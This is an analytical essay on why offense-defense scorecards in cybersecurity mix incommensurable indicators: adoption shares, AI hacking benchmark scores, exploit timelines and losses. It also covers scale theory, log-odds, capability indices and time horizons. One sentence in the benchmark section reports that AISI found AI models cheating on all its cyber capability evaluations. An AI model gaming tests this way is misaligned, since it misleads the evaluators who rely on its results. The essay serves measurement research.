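# Commensurability problems in offense-defense balance scorecards

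## What an offense-defense scorecard tries to compare

An offense-defense scorecard is a set of indicators, tracked over time, that people use to judge whether attackers or defenders are gaining. In cybersecurity, the field with the most data, a scorecard might list the share of accounts with strong login protection, the best AI system's score on a hacking test, the number of days before someone exploits a newly published software flaw, and the money that victims lose each year. These indicators have different units, and the scorecard has no rule for combining them. They are all meant to help assess the offense-defense balance, which is how hard or costly attack is relative to defense for a given technology and given actors.

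### A ratio of costs

The phrase "offense-defense balance" comes from security studies, the academic field that deals with war and military power. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that shifts in the balance have a large effect on the risk of war. Critics objected that the theory's adherents had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered both objections by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take a piece of territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

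Say a defender holds a border province with an army that cost $1 billion. If an attacker would need $3 billion of forces to seize it, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. If $500 million would do, the ratio is 0.5 and offense has it. The division makes sense because both halves are already in money: somebody has priced the tanks, the fuel, the training and the fortifications beforehand. (In cybersecurity, where attackers publish no accounts, that pricing is the hard part.)

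The idea carried over to computing with little change. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the balance as the comparative investment each side needs in order to win. It also cites an earlier result that the effect of both sides investing more depends on how much they already spend. When spending is low, more investment tends to help the attacker, because any flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed. It tends to help the defender when spending is high, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a defender who spends enough could find them all. So even for one technology, the balance need not be a single number, since it can vary with the level of spending.

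*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of the AI arms race in cybersecurity, works with a ratio of a different kind. Write $q$ for the level of insecurity, $a$ for investment in offensive AI and $d$ for investment in defensive AI. Then

$$R = \frac{\partial q/\partial a}{-\,\partial q/\partial d}$$

The numerator of $R$ is how much insecurity rises with one more unit of offensive AI, and the denominator is how much it falls with one more unit of defensive AI. When $R$ is above 1, the attacker's next unit raises insecurity more than the defender's next unit lowers it. In Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, by contrast, high values favor defense. $R$ compares the effects of the next unit of spending, not of total spending, so a defender can have a low $R$ and still suffer break-ins every week. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only if $a$ and $d$ are in the same unit. Changing $a$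 from thousands of dollars to millions while leaving $d$ alone multiplies $R$ by a thousand, even though nothing real has changed.

Outside such models, people use the phrase much more loosely. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) opens with a question he hears all the time, "Who's winning on the internet, the attackers or the defenders?", and says he can only give a hand-wavy answer. A framework of metrics in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) prompted his post. Healey and Jain take winning to mean a lasting shift of system-wide advantages away from attackers.

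Attackers can do better even when attacks get no cheaper relative to defense. Suppose the number of criminal groups doubles while the cost of each break-in stays the same. Losses go up, and by ordinary standards attackers are doing better, but the cost of attack relative to defense has not changed. Or suppose a good, cheap defense exists and firms don't buy it. Murphy and Stone think this is roughly the condition of what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, understaff security and apply patches late. Attackers can do well against these firms even if the technology would strongly favor a defender who used it. A loss total combines the effects of technology, the number of criminals and the habits of the victims.

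### What goes on the scorecard

The demand for a measure comes largely from people who want to shift the offense-defense balance deliberately and to know whether their efforts are working. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described d/acc, his approach to finding and speeding up technologies that favor defenders. The "d" stands for "defensive," among other things. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends investing in AI research that helps cyber defense more than offense. It warns that AI may come to help attackers more, partly because a defender has to run expensive models across everything it owns while an attacker can pick one spot. But it treats the outcome as undecided and as something people can measure and shape.

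Many of the candidate technologies serve both sides, which makes the question harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds vulnerabilities, which defenders can use to patch systems and attackers can use to break in. Policymakers, investors and researchers therefore have to weigh whether a defensive development brings a net security benefit after subtracting the harm it enables. To decide whether such a tool should exist, they only need to rank the world with it against the world without it by safety, but to decide whether it deserves $50 million that could go to something else, they need to know how much safer it makes the world.

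Four families of indicator supply most of the lines on such a scorecard:

- Adoption shares count the proportion of accounts, firms or devices that use a given protection.
- Benchmark scores count the proportion of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system completes.
- Exploit timelines count the days from the public disclosure of a software flaw to its first known use in an attack, with a negative number if the attack came first.
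- Loss figures count the money that victims report losing to attacks over some period.

Real examples are easy to find, at least in cybersecurity. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Healey and Jain cite Google's estimate that the time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023, and FBI data in which total losses rose sharply while the number of complaints fell.

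### Ranking without a shared unit

Two quantities are *commensurable* if we can measure both in the same unit, and so add and subtract amounts of them. They are *comparable* if we can rank them as better or worse, with or without a shared unit. Philosophers draw this distinction mostly when discussing values like pleasure and fairness, but it also applies well to scorecards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007, revised 2021) opens with the example of a square. Its diagonal is plainly longer than its side, but the ancient Greeks could not state exactly how much longer because they had no irrational numbers. Things that lack a common unit can still be ranked. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, makes the same distinction but adds that the Greek case was not true incommensurability, because the real numbers put both lengths on one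 scale (1 and √2). The apparent lack of a common unit is sometimes due to missing mathematics, and on a scorecard it may be due to missing data.

Definitions of "incommensurable" vary. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to pairs where neither item is better and the two are not equally good. It notes that Chang and others use the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, which is a scale with units. Chang's sense is the relevant one for scorecards, where the difficulty is that a ranking may still be possible without a unit.

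Chang also argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. One painting can beat another on market value while the two are incomparable on beauty. "Defenders gained" is incomplete because it doesn't name a covering consideration, which could be break-ins at banks, household savings, or the wages a criminal group has to pay. Two analysts who give opposite verdicts on the same scorecard may be using different covering considerations.

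Chang distinguishes a weak form of incommensurability, in which no single unit measures all values, from a strong form, in which no unit measures even two of them together. A scorecard might suffer from only the weak form, with some pairs of lines that convert into each other tolerably well but no unit that covers every line. Even without a precise unit, one item may be better than another by a rough range of amounts. Chang also finds in Aristotle the idea that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes where no true common measure exists. Most attempts to repair a scorecard by converting its lines into dollars use money in this way.

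Two quantities can share a unit without being comparable. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard example in ISO's *Quantities and units*. Torque and energy have the same dimension, force times distance, but by convention metrologists do not treat them as quantities of the same kind. Percentages are a much worse problem. A spreadsheet can subtract a percentage of benchmark tasks from a percentage of accounts, but the result is not a percentage of either tasks or accounts.

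### Which arithmetic the numbers permit

The standard account of what one can do with numbers comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years, without agreeing, over whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens suggested that its members were using the word "measurement" for several things. Numbers can represent facts under different rules, and the rules determine which calculations are meaningful. His test, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, is whether a statistic stays the same when one legitimate way of writing the numbers replaces another, such as inches replacing centimeters.

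Numbers that only label things, like those on football shirts, are weaker than any scale that matters here. An *ordinal* scale records only order. Places in a race are ordinal because they show who beat whom but not by how much. Any relabeling that keeps the order is equally valid, so medians can be used but averages cannot. For example, if one team finishes first and fourth and another finishes second and third, both average 2.5. Relabeling fourth place as 10 keeps the order but raises the first team's average to 5.5, while the second team's stays at 2.5.

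An *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also fixes the size of the gaps between values, so subtraction and averaging work. Ratios don't work because the zero is a convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the ratio changes when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit (68°F and 50°F).

A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so if one quantity is twice another, it is twice as large in any unit. A two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank whether we measure them in meters or feet. Counts and durations are also measured on ratio scales. Calendar dates are measured only on an interval scale, though the time between two dates is a ratio quantity.

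Stevens was willing to let people break these rules. He noted that psychologists constantly average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the real gaps between scores are unequal. Statisticians have criticized the scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that software designers revived it without addressing the classical criticisms. The scheme is more useful for questioning what a number means than for forbidding calculations with it.

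The same number can be on different scales depending on what it represents. An AI system that solves 45 tasks out of 100 has solved one and a half times as many as a system that solves 30, but it is not necessarily one and a half times as good at hacking. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that researchers often select a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps to be meaningful. Two valid measures of one ability can also diverge widely. A chess engine's playing strength can keep rising as its makers add computing power, but its win rate against humans cannot exceed 100%, which a cheap smartphone already reaches. Fogelson and colleagues also note that offense and defense need not share a performance scale. One model may get better at finding flaws while a different model gets better at writing patches, and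 the outcome depends on how those two abilities interact.

### An invented scorecard

The figures below cover two years in an imaginary economy. Phishing-resistant login means a method, such as a passkey, that gives a fake website nothing it can reuse. The median time to exploit is the middle value when the cases are sorted from fastest to slowest.

| Indicator (invented data) | Start | Two years later |
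|---|---|---|
| Accounts with phishing-resistant login | 90% | 98% |
| Best AI score on an offensive benchmark | 30% | 45% |
| Median time to exploit | 30 days | 6 days |
| Reported annual losses | $10bn | $12bn |

Who gained?

One line favored defenders and three favored attackers. But counting lines treats them as equally important, and the count would change if someone split the login figure into one line for banks and one for email. Netting the two percentages favors offense, which gained 15 points to defense's 8. If the login change is instead described by the share of accounts still exposed, it is a fivefold drop, from 10% to 2%, which looks much more impressive than a benchmark score that rose by half. The time to exploit also shrank fivefold, but that doesn't mean the two changes cancel out.

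The Small Improvement Argument, named by Chang, suggests that the defenders' gains and the attackers' gains were not exactly equal. If they were, any small extra gain for the defenders would put them ahead. But if the login figure rose to 98.5% and everything else stayed the same, hardly anyone who had called the result a draw would feel confident that the defenders had won.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. The two sides may be incomparable, or "better" may be too vague to settle the matter. They may also be "on a par", as Chang holds about some cases, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Or a ranking may exist that we don't know enough to find. For the invented scorecard, this last possibility probably explains much of the difficulty. In an economy like this one, attackers and defenders would each have spent a definite amount of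 money, and attack either would or would not have become cheaper relative to defense, but the scorecard's four lines are compatible with both outcomes.

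## Why adoption rates, benchmark scores, exploit times and losses do not share a scale

The most developed real scorecard comes from a project at Columbia University, which Healey and Jain described in July 2025. It sorts indicators into three categories: threat (what attackers do and how their groups are faring), vulnerability (the weaknesses open to them), and consequence (the incidents and costs that follow). Healey and Jain write propositions about what defenders would expect to observe if the advantage were shifting their way, then look for relevant statistics that companies and governments already publish, rather than collecting their own data. For instance, if defenders were winning, attackers would have to give up easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, for harder ones. Defenders would also catch intruders sooner, and criminal groups would earn less and have trouble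 recruiting.

Indicators of threat mostly improved. The security company Mandiant reported that firms took over 400 days to detect and eject an intruder in 2011 and take about a dozen today. Indicators of vulnerability also improved. Veracode, which scans its customers' software, found that the share of applications free of the best-known serious flaws rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. But indicators of consequences mostly worsened. According to the research firm Cyentia, a typical firm was 3.7 times more likely to have an incident than in 2008, and most measures of loss had risen.

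*Wait, Are We Winning?!*, Aspen Digital's 2026 update on software security, uses the same framework. It reports that severe flaws were still getting rarer and firms were fixing flaws slightly faster. But the share of applications with "security debt" (known flaws left open for more than a year) had risen from 42% to 49%, as new flaws joined the backlog faster than firms cleared it. Even within the vulnerability category, some measures are now improving while others are getting worse.

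### When the direction of the trends is enough

Healey and Jain know that their data are poor. They argue that policymakers need trends and can do without exact values, and that agreement between sources with different data justifies more confidence. Healey's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) had already argued that judging relative advantage over time did not require exact measurement. *Is Defense Winning?*, the project's slides by Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), states the test more precisely as whether different sources that report on the same proposition agree in direction, and calls the resulting indicators "good enough for now". Without them, policymakers may well have no indicators at all, since the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) reports that they cannot currently tell from data whether things are getting better or worse.

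The defense works well for sources that measure the same thing. Suppose three sources each have a 70% chance of getting the direction of a trend right, their errors are independent, and we start with no opinion. If all three report an improvement, the chance that things really improved is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 93\%$$

Comparing the direction of a change does not require shared units, even when sources disagree about its size. Healey and Jain report that Veracode's analysis of one scoring system showed a 50% fall in how exploitable flaws are between 2020 and 2025, while the Aspen update puts the fall at nearly a third in under five years.

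If the three sources split two to one, the same calculation gives 70%, which is no better than using one source. This problem is familiar, and more data would help.

Conflict between categories is worse because it can arise even when every measurement is correct. For example, defenders can catch intruders sooner while more firms suffer incidents. If every line on a scorecard favors defenders, they are ahead regardless of how the lines are weighted. Once a single line favors attackers, the verdict depends on how much improvement on one line offsets a given deterioration on another, which can't be determined from a scorecard that records only the direction of each change. Healey and Jain's own results are mixed in this way.

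Healey and Jain offer a weighting in words, saying that reducing threat and vulnerability matters little unless consequences also fall. They also quote the security expert Rick Howard, who would define winning as a lower probability that any organization suffers a material cyber event in a given year. Cyentia's figure counts heavily against the defenders under Howard's definition, but they may be gaining under Healey and Jain's, which concerns system-wide advantage. Healey and Jain suggest that tougher defenses have driven out weak criminal groups and left "fewer but fiercer predators", which would reconcile the trends. This explanation is plausible, but the directions of the trends alone don't establish it.

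### Where the lines fail to match

The obvious obstacle is that the measures use different units. A national dashboard that Aspen Digital proposed would include the number of incidents, the time to contain them, the money lost and the percentage of jobs unfilled. Several other mismatches would remain even if every measure were a percentage.

Each percentage is a share of something different. Veracode's 52% is a share of applications, and Cyentia's figure is a share of firms. A large firm may run thousands of applications, and an attacker may need only one of them. An average over firms and an average weighted by revenue could even move in opposite directions, because since 2008 companies with over $1 billion in revenue have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. Incidents are also hard to count. Healey asks whether the Russian intrusion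 through the software company SolarWinds should count as one campaign, 110 organizations actively broken into, or 18,000 organizations exposed. One academic dataset held 267 incidents for a decade, while an industry database from the same period listed nearly 30,000 confirmed incidents in a single year.

For some indicators, it isn't clear whether an increase favors attackers or defenders. Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders learn about only when someone uses it in an attack. Healey and Jain, and the Aspen update after them, take the increase as a sign of progress, because quick patching forces attackers to use up expensive secret flaws. Yet in 2021 Healey had listed more zero-days in use, with longer lifespans, as a sign that attackers were gaining. Either reading could be right, since attackers might be desperate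 or might have found a cheaper way to discover flaws.

Prices could help here, since cheap discovery ought to push them down. The 2024 slides cite Crowdfense, a company that trades in such flaws, whose price for a complete iPhone exploit went from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024. That supports the optimistic reading for those years, although more buyers would also raise the price. (The time to exploit has the same problem. Healey and Jain count its fall as good news for defenders, which many people would dispute.)

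The measures also have different limits. In the invented scorecard, login protection started at 90%, so defenders could gain at most 10 percentage points. The benchmark rose by 15, so defenders would have lost a comparison in percentage points even if they had protected every account in the economy. Losses have no upper limit, and time to exploit can fall below zero.

The measures also refer to different times. Losses show up in the data only after attackers get access to a capability and learn to use it, and victims notice and report the damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured one of these delays. In July 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A scorecard for a single year may therefore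 list that year's best benchmark score next to losses that attackers caused with the previous year's tools. Shifting one measure by a fixed number of months would not fix this, because the delay changes.

A count of attacks or flaws includes only what somebody noticed. Healey pointed out in 2021 that the speed of detection had improved enormously: nearly 70% of breaches in 2016 went unnoticed for months or more, and by 2020 about that share came to light within days. But Healey suspected that ransomware explained much of the change, since criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. (The later article with Jain reports that Mandiant's decline holds up after controlling for ransomware, so the improvement seems to be at least partly real.)

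AI has made this problem bigger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examined serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations around the time Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Recorded flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. People were searching harder, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for it, and the software itself had presumably not become much worse in a few weeks. Epoch AI could not say how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the spending.

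Finally, benchmark scores measure what a system can do in a test, while loss totals reflect what people actually did. In AISI's simulated corporate networks, the AI started with a foothold and faced no active defenses. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack alone also leave out any help defenders get from the same technology. Only one of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks Epoch AI gathered was explicitly about defense.

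### A change of scale that reverses the verdict

We could ignore all these problems and compare the two percentages in the invented scorecard. Offense gained more in percentage points, but percentage points are only one way to express a share.

Another way is to use odds, which compare the part that has some property with the part that lacks it. At 90% adoption there are nine protected accounts for every exposed one, so the odds are 9 to 1. The log-odds of a share $p$ are the natural logarithm of its odds:

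$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 50% has log-odds of zero. As the share approaches 100% the log-odds grow without limit, so the ceiling disappears.

| Invented data | Start | Two years later | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with phishing-resistant login | 90% (9 to 1) | 98% (49 to 1) | 8 | 1.69 |
| Best AI score on an offensive benchmark | 30% (3 to 7) | 45% (9 to 11) | 15 | 0.65 |

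Defense is now well ahead. To match the gain in login protection, the benchmark score would have had to reach 38% measured in percentage points, or 70% measured in log-odds. For any score between 38% and 70%, which side gained more depends on the scale used.

Percentage points are an appropriate scale if each newly protected account averts as much harm as any other, and each newly solved benchmark task enables as much harm as any other. This could be roughly true of accounts if attackers chose victims at random. It is less plausible for benchmark tasks, since some are trivial and others would challenge an expert. Even if both assumptions held, we would still need to know how many protected accounts offset one solved task.

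Log-odds are appropriate if the share follows an S-shaped curve driven by some hidden quantity. New technologies often spread this way, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again among the last adopters. On a log-odds scale, going from 98% to 99% adoption is about as big an advance as going from 90% to 95%. Benchmark scores tend to follow a similar curve, because a test usually has many tasks of middling difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, fits benchmark scores on a log-odds scale. The zero and unit of its capability scale are arbitrary, but they don't affect its price index.

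The arbitrary unit matters for a scorecard. Even if log-odds are the right scale for both adoption and benchmark scores, they measure different hidden quantities, something like users' willingness to switch to a new login method in one case and something like hacking skill in the other. A gain of 1.69 in one doesn't cancel a gain of 1.69 in the other, so we can't conclude that defense is winning from the log-odds in the table, or that offense is winning from the percentage points.

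### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score depends on the tasks as much as on the system. In the results that Epoch AI compiled, Claude Mythos Preview scored 29% on a benchmark that required complete simulated attacks and 100% on one that consisted of 405 smart contracts, which are small programs that control money on a blockchain. On the second, the model passed if any of eight attempts succeeded. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A system that succeeds on a fifth of its tries will succeed at least once in eight independent tries about 83% of the time.

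The highest possible score is often unclear. The ExploitGym benchmark contains 898 real software flaws and asks the AI to use each one to run code of its choice. Its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks, and a raw score of 45% becomes 69%. Passes can also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behavior in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some passes may not demonstrate the skill being tested.

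Benchmark scores also become less informative as systems improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years are becoming too easy within months. Once scores are near the maximum, they have little room to rise, so flat scores may hide rapid progress.

The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why a score can rank systems without showing how much better one is than another. We use the score to infer the skill that the test samples, and that skill to infer the broader ability behind it. The ranking can be correct even if score, skill and ability are only loosely related, but the scores show the size of the differences in ability only if all three are very closely related, as when we time a sprinter to measure how fast they run.

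### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

One repair is to combine many benchmarks and estimate the ability behind all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement in capability then lets the model solve most of them.

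The log-odds of the score are $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$. So on any one benchmark, equal gains in log-odds are equal gains in capability, but the conversion rate depends on the slope $\alpha_b$, which differs between benchmarks. The 0.65 gain in log-odds in the invented scorecard would be about 1.3 units of capability if the slope were 0.5, and about 0.3 units if it were 2.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model has to take every benchmark. If a few models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, and models that took only one of the tests can then be placed on the same scale. The equation fits equally well if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a positive number and divide the slopes by the same number. The researchers therefore fixed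 the scale by giving one easy language test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like Celsius, this is an interval scale, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more capable.

Even the intervals rest on assumptions. The essay on the missing y-axis points out that the S-shaped curve determines the size of each interval and that other curves may fit the data just as well, though it concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem, it argues, is that people design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time, so a change in how they write tests could look like a change in the speed of AI progress. Ho and colleagues also admit that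 arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two practically doubles its weight.

Epoch AI's combined cyber index can still correct mistakes. When Mythos Preview came out, some people thought it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the top of several older tests. The index includes newer and harder tests, and it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

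Building one such index for attack and another for defense would not show which is improving faster over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the procedure scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the two indexes would rise together whatever had really happened. The procedure can still reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models that is unusually strong in one area.

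### Restating scores as hours of human work

Another repair gives the scale a more familiar unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to hacking. AISI assigns each task an expert completion time, runs the models on all the tasks, and estimates the length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes by this measure.

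AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but it is hard to say by how much because the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also has few human timings for these long tasks and relies on experts' guesses for most of the suite.

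The measured horizon also depends on how much computing a model can use. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that results would be comparable over time. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, found that raising the cap to 50 million tokens lifted the best horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. So neither the horizon nor its growth rate means much unless the cap is stated too.

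Other groups' figures need similar care. Lyptus Research, in results reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, gave the best models of early 2026 a time horizon of about three hours, but for a 50% chance of success and a budget of two million tokens. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) had earlier estimated much shorter horizons than METR's software work. Peters took many of the human times from the fastest solvers in hacking competitions. If the quickest team finishes a task in ten minutes that would take a typical expert an hour, an AI that completes it gets credit for only ten minutes. The growth rates agree much better than the levels do. Lyptus found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, close to AISI's 4.7, and Healey and Jain look for this kind of agreement between sources.

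Horizons and index points can also be roughly converted into each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, it reported that a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. A scorecard could report the same progress as "up 20 points" or "up sixteenfold", and readers would probably react very differently to each.

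Both repairs make attack scores comparable with one another, but not with logins or losses. An hour of expert work doesn't convert to any particular number of protected accounts. It can't even be subtracted from a time to exploit, although both are durations, because one measures skilled labor and the other measures calendar time between two events. As for losses, AISI says that its results don't show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. Doubling a model's horizon from seven hours to 14 might endanger no additional accounts if the exposed ones already took only ten minutes to break into, or a great many if the protection on them takes an expert ten hours to defeat.

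## Comparing exploitation times with patching times

When a software flaw becomes public, attackers try to exploit it before defenders install the fix. Both sides' speed can be measured in days, so a scorecard could track the gap between them from year to year, but only if both numbers describe the same contest. If they do, and attackers take five days while defenders take 43, defenders are 38 days too slow. However, even the two best-known measurements of attackers' speed disagree.

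### Two measurements of one delay

The average time to exploit that Healey and Jain cite, which fell from 63 days to five, comes from Google's Mandiant. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 32 days for 2021–22. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days, meaning that attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

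The other series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. The site's *Methodology* lists the yearly figures as of May 2026. Its trimmed mean is an average that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

| Year | Mandiant, mean (days) | Clock, median (days) | Clock, trimmed mean (days) | Clock, share exploited by day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
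| 2018 | 63 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2019 | 63 | 485 | 613 | 22% |
| 2020 | 44 | 231 | 487 | 23% |
| 2021 | 32 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2022 | 32 | 68 | 263 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | −7 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 (to May) | – | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% |

The 2018 figures differ twelvefold. Comparing Mandiant's mean with the Clock's median doesn't explain the gap, because the Clock's own mean for 2018 is even further from Mandiant's 63. Mandiant also counts from the release of the patch, while the Clock counts from the day the US National Vulnerability Database publishes the flaw. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's study of 2018 and 2019, found that patches followed disclosure by about nine days on average.

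The choice of flaws matters more. Metrick and colleagues studied 60 flaws, and attackers had used most of them before a patch came out. The Clock has 273 flaws from 2018, and attackers had used only 19% of them by publication day. It includes every flaw on either the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws or the company VulnCheck's.

The measured delay also depends on which event counts as exploitation. CISA launched its list in November 2021, and for CISA's entries the Clock uses the date on which CISA added the flaw. Suppose a flaw became public in June 2018 and attackers used it a week later. If CISA's entry is the earliest dated record, the Clock's delay for that flaw is about 1,250 days. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, CISA supplies only 7% of the Clock's dates and VulnCheck supplies 74%. The other 19%, mainly for older flaws, are dates on which somebody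 published code that exploits the flaw, which may be long before or after the first attack. Using publication of code as the end point can give a very different answer. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker’s First-Mover Advantage* did this and found a median of 5.5 days for a sample from late 2017.

The sampling rule also changes partway through Mandiant's series. Metrick and colleagues included old flaws if attackers first used them during the study period, and two of their examples have identifiers from 2010 and 2012 but no observed attack until 2019. A single nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the average of 60 flaws, so one such case could account for most of the 63 days (unless Mandiant left it out as an outlier). The later samples contain only flaws that became public in the years under study, which rules out delays of that length.

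Outliers also affect the 2023 average. Mandiant removed 15 of them to get its average of five days, and prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports an average of 47 days with them included. That is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22, although Mandiant may have removed outliers from the earlier figure too.

Mandiant and the Zero Day Clock also treat negative delays differently. Mandiant includes them in its mean, so every attack that precedes the patch lowers the average. More than half of the flaws in its 2018–19 sample were exploited before the patch, so the median was already below zero, and a series of medians would have shown no collapse. The Clock keeps negative delays down to −180 days and discards anything lower, on the grounds that such values usually come from identifiers assigned long after the event. An earlier version set all negative values to zero when computing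 medians, and counted public demonstration code as an exploit. Method changes like these can alter the figures for past years. Resilient Cyber, writing about an earlier version, gave the 2021 median as 84 days, while the May table gives 68.

### How a short watch shortens the average

Even a perfectly consistent method would have trouble with recent years, because nobody has had time to see the slow attacks.

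Suppose the delay between disclosure and first attack is always spread evenly between zero and four years. For flaws that researchers have watched for four years, the average delay is two years. For flaws they have watched for only one year, the data contain only delays shorter than a year, which average six months. The second average is 75% lower, although attackers are no faster. A chart of flaws watched for four, three, two and one years would show the average delay falling steadily from 24 months to 18, 12 and 6. Using the median wouldn't help, because it equals the mean when delays are evenly spread.

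This is *truncation*, in which cases drop out of the data because their delay is longer than the observation period. The Clock is subject to truncation because it leaves out the roughly 98.5% of published flaws with no confirmed attack, including those that attackers will first use next year. At the time of the May 2026 audit, no flaw published after March 2024 could have had a delay of 771 days, the median for 2018. The Clock acknowledges that incomplete observation biases its recent values downward.

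The blogger Jericho, in *Zero Day Clock*, makes a broader complaint. In 2018 hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws, so the early data are sparse and many of the dates were assigned later. Jericho also found two definitions of the interval on the site, one ending with an attack and the other when an exploit becomes available. (The site now uses the first.) A flaw may also enter CVE, the public catalog that the Clock draws on, long after people first learned of it. Jericho thinks the chart mostly shows skewed data, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, and for 2024 it has 89 zero-days where the Clock then had 320.

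By August 2026, the Clock's trimmed mean for the year had fallen to −23 hours. In *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Gerlach (2026) grants that truncation affects recent years but argues that the minus sign must be real, because truncation can only pull an average toward zero, never below it.

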